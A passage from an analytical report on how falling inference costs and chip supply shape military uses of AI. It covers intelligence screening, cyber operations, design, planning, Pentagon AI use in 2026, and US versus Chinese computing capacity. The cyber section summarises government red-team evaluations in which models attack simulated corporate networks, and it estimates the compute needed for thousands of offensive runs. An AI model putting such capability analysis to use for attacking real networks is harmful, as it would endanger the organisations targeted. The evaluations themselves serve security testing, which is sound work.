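The fastest estimated declines are in the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this price fell at least tenfold for equivalent performance between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying study found yearly falls of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower because they counted the additional tokens that newer models use, covered far more models, and left out the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

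In a more recent report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) also estimated the cost of whole tasks. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that the cost had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI repeated the figure in September 2026 under the headline that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology.

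*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. It uses about 21,000 list prices and a scale of model capability built from public test scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for a given capability. That price fell about 40 percent a year, a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. All of the decline came in 2025.

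Zhu has withdrawn a result for the price per completed task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper, because the data do not establish it. The figure for each model's token use per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The intervals for the price per task are wide enough to include both rises and falls. The estimates also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they cannot test the 13-fold figure.

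Zhu's index covers the whole market, including many models that a careful buyer would pass over. A military service would look for the cheapest model good enough for a particular job, and the studies of fixed performance come closer to measuring what it would pay. This explains only part of the gap between the findings, because even when Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a given capability level, its price per token fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year, depending on the level.

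The faster estimates also call for caution because they all rely on test scores to decide when a cheap new model equals an expensive old one. Zhu checked nine of the tests that anchor the capability scale and found that six behaved differently for newer models, which is consistent with the questions having leaked into training data. If a cheap model scores well partly because it was trained on the questions, it may do worse on an intelligence service's own material, and the true fall in cost is smaller than measured. Removing the six tests lowered Zhu's central estimate of the fall to about 30 percent a year.

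The cost of meeting a fixed standard seems likely to fall 5- to 10-fold a year for work that resembles the tests, which is a reasonable central range for planning. The fall may have been slower in 2026.

### From market prices to a state's own chips

Those are market prices, and a state that owns its chips will not see the whole decline. Prices can fall because sellers accept smaller margins, which leaves the compute per task unchanged. They also fall because newer chips do more work per dollar, which helps a military only when it buys them. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at openly available models, whose prices are closer to the cost of running them, and then removed the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include better training data and small models trained to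 imitate large ones.

A service with a fixed stock of chips should therefore expect its compute per task to fall about 3-fold a year, well below the 5- to 10-fold fall in prices. Even that fall depends on installing new models. Zhu found that the list prices of models already on sale fell only about 7 percent a year, and that half of the index's total decline came in two months when new models entered it. A service that stays with the model it approved last year may see little improvement, while one that upgrades will see its compute per task fall in steps.

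### How long the delay lasts

With a rate for the fall in cost, the condition for the exploitation date, *U*(*t*) ≥ *D* × *c*(*t*), becomes an estimate of the delay. Let *S* be the shortfall on the capability date, meaning how many times larger the need is than the capacity. If compute per task falls by a factor of *f* each year and capacity grows by a factor of *g*, the shortfall after *t* years is *S* ÷ (*f* × *g*)^*t*. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for the time gives

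*T* = ln(*S*) ÷ ln(*f* × *g*).

With a 100-fold shortfall and capacity that doubles every year, the delay *T* is 2 years if costs fall 5-fold a year and 6.6 years if they do not fall. The table gives *T* for other rates with the same shortfall.

| Yearly fall in cost per task | Capacity constant | Capacity doubles yearly | Capacity quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never ends | 6.6 | 3.3 |
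| 1.7-fold | 8.7 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The last column is close to what the whole industry has managed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, which often limits inference, grows 4.1-fold a year. A military service's capacity may grow more slowly, since it depends on the service's budget and on approved buildings.

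The two rates must be in matching units. A planner can combine the fall in compute per task with the growth in computing capacity, or the fall in price per task with the growth in the budget. Combining the fall in price with the growth in capacity counts better chips twice and makes the delay look too short.

Because the time needed to close a shortfall grows with the logarithm of its size, a large error in estimating the shortfall changes that time fairly little. If *f* × *g* is 10, a 1,000-fold shortfall takes three years to close and a 100-fold shortfall takes two. In the 100-fold case, the service can do 1 percent of the work at the start and 10 percent after a year, and it doesn't reach 50 percent until the last four months.

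By the same formula, at the same combined rate of 10, a state with ten times as much capacity reaches full scale one year sooner. Suppose state A gets a model a year before state B but has a tenth of B's capacity, and that on the day A gets the model the shortfalls are 1,000-fold for A and 100-fold for B. If both benefit from the same improvements in efficiency, A can run the capability at full scale three years after that day and B two years after it, though B will have had the model for only one year. A's head start still gives it a year in which it alone can do a few of the most valuable tasks. If B had to develop the efficiency improvements itself, starting when it got the model, the two would reach full scale at the same time.

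### When the rates do not hold

The formula applies only if demand stays fixed. If the number of tasks grows by a factor of *h* each year, the denominator becomes ln(*f* × *g* ÷ *h*). If costs fall fivefold and capacity doubles each year, a yearly doubling of demand lengthens the delay from 2 years to 2.9. At the same rates, the gap never closes if demand grows tenfold a year.

Falling costs can themselves increase the number of tasks, since work that was not worth doing at $300 may be worth doing at $30. If the number of tasks rises in exact proportion to the fall in cost, only new capacity can end the shortage, which takes 6.6 years in the example. That figure overstates the harm, because the service still finishes the original tasks on the original schedule as long as they keep their priority. The remaining shortage affects only work that the service had not previously considered worth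 the cost of computing.

The cost may not fall at a constant rate. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond scores, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. If the cost of a new military capability fell at the faster rate and inference capacity doubled each year, a 100-fold shortfall in capacity would close in about 13 months.

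The delay begins again with each better model. If every new model arrives with a 100-fold shortfall in inference compute, and closing it takes two years, the models a military service can run at full scale will always be two years old. A service that insists on the newest model for all its work may fall further behind each year, even if its capacity doubles annually, because the cost of running leading models on standard tests rose at least 3-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

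### Whether last year's capability is enough

An armed service could avoid much of the delay by using the older capability, which is cheap by the time the new one appears. If the cost falls 5-fold a year, work that cost $100 two years ago costs $4 now. The saving comes mainly from newer, smaller models that match the old one, since the old model's own price hardly changes.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) analyzes the similar case of training, where improving efficiency lets more actors afford a given capability, while those who spend the most reach the next one first. Whether the leaders keep a useful advantage depends on the task. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds almost no practical value. For example, software has recognized handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since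 the early 2000s. Transcribing clear recordings or sorting documents by subject may already be close to such a ceiling.

The older model is a poor substitute when the value comes from outperforming an opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a trader with a slight speed advantage can capture most of the profit. The same is partly true of cyber operations. If a defender has used this year's model to find and fix the flaws in its software, an attacker with last year's model may find little left to exploit, however many copies it runs.

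Compute still matters once performance reaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that actors with more inference compute could still run more copies of a model, or faster ones, after others had caught up in performance. If two services had equally good translation models, the one with more compute could translate more intercepts before the information went stale.

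## How much inference intelligence, cyber, design and planning work would use

A shortage of chips can limit an armed service only if it has more useful work for models than its chips can handle. Armed services rarely publish how many tokens they use, so most of the workloads below are hypothetical. They assume the same illustrative chip as the copy calculation. The chip processes 2,000 tokens a second, or about 173 million a day, when running a model with 49 billion active parameters, and a tenth as many when running a model ten times as large.

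### Intelligence

One task in signals intelligence is to read an intercepted message and decide whether an analyst should see it. Suppose a service collects a million messages a day and its model processes 5,000 tokens for each, counting the message, some background and a short assessment. Processing the resulting 5 billion tokens a day would occupy about 29 chips, and even the larger model would need only 290.

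If the same service gave each of its 100,000 staff ten agents that run continuously, the million agents would write 50 million tokens a second at 50 tokens each. Writing alone would take 25,000 chips and about 35 megawatts, more than 800 times the screening load. If the agents also read eight new tokens for each one they write, they would need 225,000 chips. With the larger model and the fivefold loss to long texts, the original 25,000 chips would rise to 1.25 million, drawing 1.75 gigawatts. Based on measured agent counts for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a million agents would need about 17,000 GB300 chips or 700,000 of the older H200s.

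Ten agents may be close to the most that one person can supervise. If each agent completed four hour-long tasks a day, the person would have 40 results to review, which would take almost seven hours at ten minutes each. More agents would help only if a program or another model could do some of the checking.

Most intelligence work would probably fall between these two loads. A service could screen every message with little compute and then have an agent investigate those that look important, comparing each with older reports and other sources. If the screening flagged 1 percent of the million messages and each investigation took a million tokens, the follow-up would need 58 chips, or 580 if it flagged 10 percent.

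Extra computing could also be most valuable in the follow-up. Suppose only 100 of the million messages matter, and the screening model catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. Analysts would receive 90 real finds and about 10,000 false alarms. Running the same model on the same messages again would repeat many of its mistakes, but an agent with access to related files might remove most of the false alarms.

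Once a service has enough copies to read every new message, more copies add nothing to screening, but they could help clear a large backlog. Ten years of old messages at the same rate would take the 29 chips another ten years to read, while 25,000 chips would finish in just over four days. The service might reread the old messages whenever it got a better model, if that model was likely to find things the last one had missed. Images and video would require further computation, usually more per item than a short message.

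### Cyber operations

The best public evidence on how results change with the amount of compute used comes from cyber tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. The model being tested starts with some access and must gain full control. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

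*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the institute, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

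Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model AISI tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

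That minimum, from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, fits a broader pattern in cyber and software tasks. An agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The pattern holds even for the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that the work itself requires the computing.

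AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on a given set of tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In its example, a model might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that rate held, reaching 50 percent would take about 650 million tokens.

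In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

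The illustrative chip would need about 100 hours to process 73.1 million tokens with a model of 490 billion active parameters. The $168 price implies a similar figure. If a 100-megawatt site with 71,000 chips costs $800 million a year, each chip costs about $1.30 an hour, so $168 pays for 130 chip-hours, or 65 if half the price is margin. The token count probably overstates the computation. GPT-6.2 Astra processed 1,300 tokens a second, far faster than such models write, so most of the tokens were probably text it reread at each step.

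At 100 chip-hours each, 10,000 attacks a month on networks of this kind would take about 1,400 chips and 2 megawatts of power, and would cost $1.7 million at list prices. A large offensive campaign could therefore need only modest computing, if real targets resembled the simulation.

Many targets would be harder than Zero Energy, which had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off some of Windows's defenses, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in real-world targets but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones. If a difficult target took a billion tokens, 10,000 attempts a month would need about 19,000 chips, and failed attempts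 would add to the total.

The number of foreign networks that a service can reach and has reason to attack may also be well below 10,000. It cannot repeat an attack on a live network as freely as AISI can restart a simulation. The models in The Last Ones faced no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a real operation one clumsy attempt could alert the defenders and make every later attempt less likely to succeed. Extra copies are more useful for finding flaws in software that the service holds itself, because a failed attempt there wastes only compute.

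More tokens may not make a weaker model good enough. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run with 100 million tokens cost about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got less far than GLM-5.2. The illustration assumes a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so chip counts based on 2,000 tokens a second would be too low for the hardest cyber work. On tasks that both could reliably solve, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so a service could save a lot of computing by reserving the strongest model for work that needs it.

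Defense could take more inference than attack. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), argued that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it, defenders must use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers will use exploiting them. A state also has to protect everything important, while an attacker can choose a few targets. If a state tested 10,000 of its own networks every day, and each test used as much inference as a Zero Energy run, it would need about 42,000 of the illustrative chips with the larger model. Weekly tests would need about 6,000.

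Breunig's rule may exaggerate the burden on defenders. A defender can study its own source code and settings, and when one organization finds a flaw in widely used software, a single patch protects every user who installs it. Companies would also do much of the work on commercial computing rather than on a military service's own chips. But software and networks change, so defenders would have to repeat some of the work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to identify and fix vulnerabilities within hours and to monitor their systems continuously, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

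### Design

In a design task, a language model can suggest a change to an antenna, an engine part or a missile's casing, write the input files for a simulation to test it, and interpret the results. The simulation itself is a different kind of computation, which solves equations for airflow, heat or stress. Engineers then have to build and test the most promising versions.

Inference may account for little of the computing in design work. Suppose an agent uses a million tokens on each candidate design, roughly in line with AISI's figures for tasks that take a person up to an hour. A service that examined 10,000 candidates a month would use 10 billion tokens. That would take two of the illustrative chips with the smaller model, or 19 with the larger. If each candidate also needed 100 processor-hours of simulation, the simulations would occupy about 1,400 processors around the clock. Without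 more processors, doubling the number of agents would leave more designs waiting for simulation.

AI and simulation can still compete for the same hardware. Hickey (2024) observes in *The GPT Dilemma* that computing meant for climate models can equally support military simulations. Some simulations run well on the accelerators that AI uses, so a state might have to choose which to run. Others need processors that calculate with greater precision, so extra AI chips would help them little.

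A model might reduce the number of simulations needed by learning to predict their results or by rejecting poor designs early. More inference would then mean less simulation time and fewer prototypes. The benefit would depend on how accurate the predictions were for unusual designs, which are often the ones a military most wants to explore. The remaining prototypes would still take time to build and test.

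Software is an exception, because an agent can write and test a program entirely within a data center. AISI cites an Epoch AI test in which a model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding an existing program, a job that would have taken an engineer weeks. A thousand projects of that size each month would need about 190 chips with the smaller model or 1,900 with the larger. Militaries could have many such projects in logistics, communications and weapons software, but people would still need to specify what each program should do and test it with real equipment.

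### Planning

One planning task is to compare the courses of action open to a commander and work out how an opponent might respond to each. A headquarters may face only a few dozen decisions a day that justify a large computation, but it may have to make some of them within an hour.

Running more copies does not lengthen the chain of reasoning that one copy can finish in that hour, which is about 180,000 tokens at the standard speed. A thousand copies working for an hour would occupy 25 chips with the smaller model or 250 with the larger, so the service would have enough chips to run them faster. It would have to keep those chips free or be able to interrupt other work when a decision became urgent.

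Planning further ahead can raise the demand steeply. If each decision offers three options, there are 3^*n* possible sequences of *n* decisions, so each further decision triples the computing. Eight decisions give 6,561 sequences, and twelve give 531,441. At 1,000 tokens per sequence, a full search twelve decisions deep would take 74 of the smaller-model chips for an hour, and one sixteen decisions deep would take about 6,000. These are upper limits for this example, because a capable planner would discard most of the sequences early, but they show how extending the planning horizon that Pruet and colleagues describe could require much more computing.

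Planning more decisions ahead helps only if the model predicts the opponent well enough. An error about the enemy's supplies or intentions can make a twelve-decision plan worse than a simple one that leaves room for surprises. Planners also have no quick way to test whether a military plan is right. AISI finds that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. Planning on a map with rough estimates of enemy strength seems closer to answering those medical questions than to hacking a simulated network. A good war game could provide more feedback, but only about the world as its designers modelled it.

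### Use in 2026

During the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's large language model Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir. According to War on the Rocks, an American defense publication, the command used it to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and Project Maven has since claimed a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day.

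These figures don't show how much computing Claude used. If each target had taken a million tokens, 1,000 targets in a day would have needed about six of the illustrative chips, and 5,000 would have needed about 29. At 100 million tokens each, they would have needed about 580 and 2,900 chips. A count of Claude's tokens would also leave out the computing Maven uses to analyze imagery and other data. The number of targets doesn't indicate their quality or how many of them staff would have found without Claude.

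The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, a third of the number of targets produced on the first day. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one target may take several strikes and the first day was probably unusual. Still, they give no sign that more inference would have led to more strikes.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, which opened in December 2025. In June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said 1.5 million of 3.5 million personnel were using AI every day, up from 80,000 in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). By early July the portal had nearly 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). A senior official later said it had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

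The number of prompts gives a better idea of the load. In May, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users. That is about 44 prompts per user since the launch, which suggests that most did not use the portal daily, unless many had joined only recently. The average was about 350,000 prompts a day. At 5,000 tokens per prompt, that load would have occupied only 10 of the illustrative chips, and at 100,000 tokens it would have occupied about 200. The portal would need several times as many chips at busy hours.

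AI agents could make the true load much larger. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, counts hundreds of thousands of agents deployed on GenAI.mil in the platform's first six months. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026) puts the number of custom agents at more than 100,000. Neither count includes how many ran at the same time or for how long. An agent that fills in a form once a week adds almost no load, while one that searches documents all day could use more tokens than thousands of ordinary users.

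The portal's popularity also doesn't measure demand for intelligence work. The versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are approved for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and ChatGPT's main uses there include policy, logistics and administrative documents. Classified networks could therefore be short of computing capacity even if the portal has plenty.

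### Where more copies stop helping

Output grows in proportion to inference compute only while each copy of the model has separate work to do, and it grows more slowly when many copies work on the same problem.

Some copies of the same model will repeat one another's work, since they tend to fail on the same problems. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's tests were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which means that many short attempts could not have replaced a few long ones.

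Longer attempts also become less efficient beyond some point. AISI measured the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It was high at small budgets, when almost every attempt failed, and fell as the budget grew. It then rose again because the extra tokens mostly prolonged runs in which the model had already made a fatal mistake or followed a useless idea. A service with many targets would do best to stop each attempt near the budget with the lowest cost per success and move on to the next target.

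The evidence conflicts on how far more inference can raise performance. AISI saw no plateau on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, finds that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period it covers. Models trained with more computing scored higher at any inference budget, and a model trained with a tenth as much computing needed about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. The findings may differ because the tests do, since long network attacks give a model more chances to recover from errors.

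Steps that must run in sequence also limit how much extra copies can speed up a task. If 10 percent of a task cannot be divided, then even with perfect coordination ten copies finish it about 5 times as fast as one, 100 copies about 9 times as fast, and a thousand copies just under 10 times as fast. This relation, called Amdahl's law, applies to a single task with a deadline, but it does not limit a service that can give each copy a separate task.

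Human review limits both. War on the Rocks reports that intelligence officials want to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour. At a million tokens per decision, the smaller model would need only about 140 of the illustrative chips. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each decision, 167 reviewers would have to be working at all times, or about 500 over three shifts. One person checking every decision would have 3.6 seconds for each. A service can save reviewers' time by scrutinizing the model's suggestions less, but it then accepts more errors. In the most recent public test results, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent.

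### Where computing is most likely to be the limit

Illustrative chips for each workload:

| Work | Hypothetical workload | 49 billion active parameters | 490 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence: screening | 1 million messages a day | 29 | 290 |
| Intelligence: follow-up | 10,000 investigations a day | 58 | 580 |
| Intelligence: continuous agents | 10 for each of 100,000 staff | 25,000 | 250,000 |
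| Cyber: attack | 10,000 Zero Energy runs a month | Model probably too weak | 1,400 |
| Cyber: defense | 10,000 Zero Energy runs a day | Model probably too weak | 42,000 |
| Planning | 1,000 copies for an hour | 25 | 250 |
| Design | 10,000 candidates a month, without simulation | 2 | 19 |

Of the four kinds of work, intelligence seems the most likely to be limited by computing. The material to analyze already exists, and a service can go from quick readings to long investigations without waiting for new targets or factories. Intelligence is also the only one with a reported shortage, which American spy agencies faced in 2026. Screening alone would need too few chips to cause much difficulty. A serious shortage would require AI agents useful enough for analysts to keep many of them running, and GenAI.mil's usage is not yet evidence that they are.

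Cyber work ranks a close second to intelligence. The evidence that more inference improves results is much stronger for cyber than for the other kinds of work, and a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. But attacks on a few thousand networks would use little of a large data center's computing capacity, and difficulty getting access or the risk of discovery may limit attacks before computing does. Cyber would move ahead of intelligence if defenders had to search all their important systems continuously and used the same chips as the military.

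Planning ranks third. Its total demand is small, but a headquarters could still run short of fast, immediately available computing during a crisis. Design ranks last because simulation and physical testing are likely to limit it before a shortage of inference compute does. Software development is the main exception.

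## How much AI computing the United States, China and other states have

The United States has several times as much AI computing as China, with published estimates ranging from 5 to 16 times as much. The estimates differ partly because they use different definitions of a country's computing. For example, chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data center could be counted by their location, their owner or their user.

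A government has the most control over chips in its own territory. It can also pressure its firms over their data centers abroad, though the host country may object. Rented chips are the least secure, because the owner, the host country or the chip supplier's government can cut off the tenant.

### Counting by place and by owner

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts different kinds of chips into H100-equivalents so that they can be added together. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of NVIDIA's H100. The peak for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

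In May 2025, the United States hosted nearly three quarters of the capacity in large AI clusters, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). China was second with 15 percent, according to the Epoch AI data behind that figure. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), such figures for China are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing.

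Epoch AI has since tried a different method, tracking the chips through customs records. This works because Taiwanese factories package almost all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI computing added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63 percent a year in 2022–2024 to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the data. China received 18 percent of the chips, but they were slower on average.

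Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The estimate assigns chips to the cloud company that owns them, even when only OpenAI or Anthropic uses them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the shares since 2022 apply to that total, the United States had about 12 million and China about 1.7 million. The largest operating AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI put at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. It has roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with a Chinese site.

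More recent estimates for China are higher:

| Estimate | China's total, in H100-equivalents | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026, from chip supplies | 2.7 million | Over a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026, from workloads | 2.8 million | Not estimated separately |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million | About 1.2 million |

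The first two totals come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. One article adds up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented chips, while the other infers the total from what China's AI companies appear to be running. The second method involves a good deal of guessing, so the close agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks. The figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are taken from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. The last total is calculated from ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents in large clusters and that renting supplies about a fifth of China's computing. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

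The rise during 2026 comes partly from new chips and partly from a change of method. The 16 to 1 ratio also comes from the Institute for Progress. ServerNews gives it specifically for AI training compute, so it doesn't conflict with a ratio of 7 to 1 for all AI computing.

### China's share of inference may be smaller

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips calculate, but memory often limits how many copies of a model they can run. Epoch AI therefore built a separate index for inference, described in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200.

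In mid-2026, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, made up half of the world's peak computing but 73 percent of its capacity for running agents. All other chips provided the remaining 27 percent, so a country with 10 percent of the world's computing and no Blackwell chips would have had roughly 5 percent of the world's agent capacity.

China's real share is probably somewhat higher. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips they could only have rented or smuggled. China also has many H20s, which NVIDIA designed to comply with US export controls. The H20 calculates slowly but reads memory about as fast as an H100, so it is better at inference than its H100-equivalent rating suggests. The index is theoretical, and in a test with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a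 GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

### Where China gets its chips

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing as NVIDIA in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 as NVIDIA's output grows.

Huawei's chip production is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor that holds a model's weights and caches. Epoch AI calls this memory the binding constraint, even after counting stockpiled and smuggled supplies and slower substitutes. The substitutes may hurt China's inference more than its training, because inference depends so heavily on memory speed. Processor factories are apparently a smaller obstacle. SemiAnalysis expected the advanced production lines of the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to handle 60,000 silicon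 wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that Huawei's chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

Legal imports could change the totals quickly. Since January 2026 the US government has considered applications to export NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China. Exporters must show that the sales do not reduce supply for American buyers, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States. H200 exports had reportedly been minimal as of July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so three million would have more than doubled ChinaTalk's total for April.

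Smuggling has been a large source of China's AI computing but is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing China had. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't establish what was shipped.

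### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allowed until late 2026. Epoch AI tracks overseas data centers that probably have Chinese tenants, and three in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94 percent of the computing at those sites. By ChinaTalk's count, the three Johor sites and one on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

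On November 19, 2026, a rule took effect which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on chips. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips going to a foreign data center that gives Chinese-owned companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. That is enough for about 1,000 agents at the 1.4 agents per chip that Artificial Analysis measured on the H200, so the rule covers large inference services as well as training. It can also apply to chips already in place if the data center later takes on such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

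The rule adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers with American headquarters. The rule also does not appear to cover data centers inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could claim for some of its chips. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing services and had asked Congress for clearer authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

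ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops, the growth of China's computing in large clusters will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly enough to do that. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between strict enforcement and using the controls as a bargaining chip with China, and expects something in between.

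Renting chips abroad probably does little directly for China's military, because a Chinese intelligence service would have little reason to trust a foreign-run data center in Johor with secret files. But the rented chips handle commercial work that would otherwise compete for chips inside China, so renting them leaves more domestic capacity for the armed forces to draw on.

### Why a chip gap affects copies more than models

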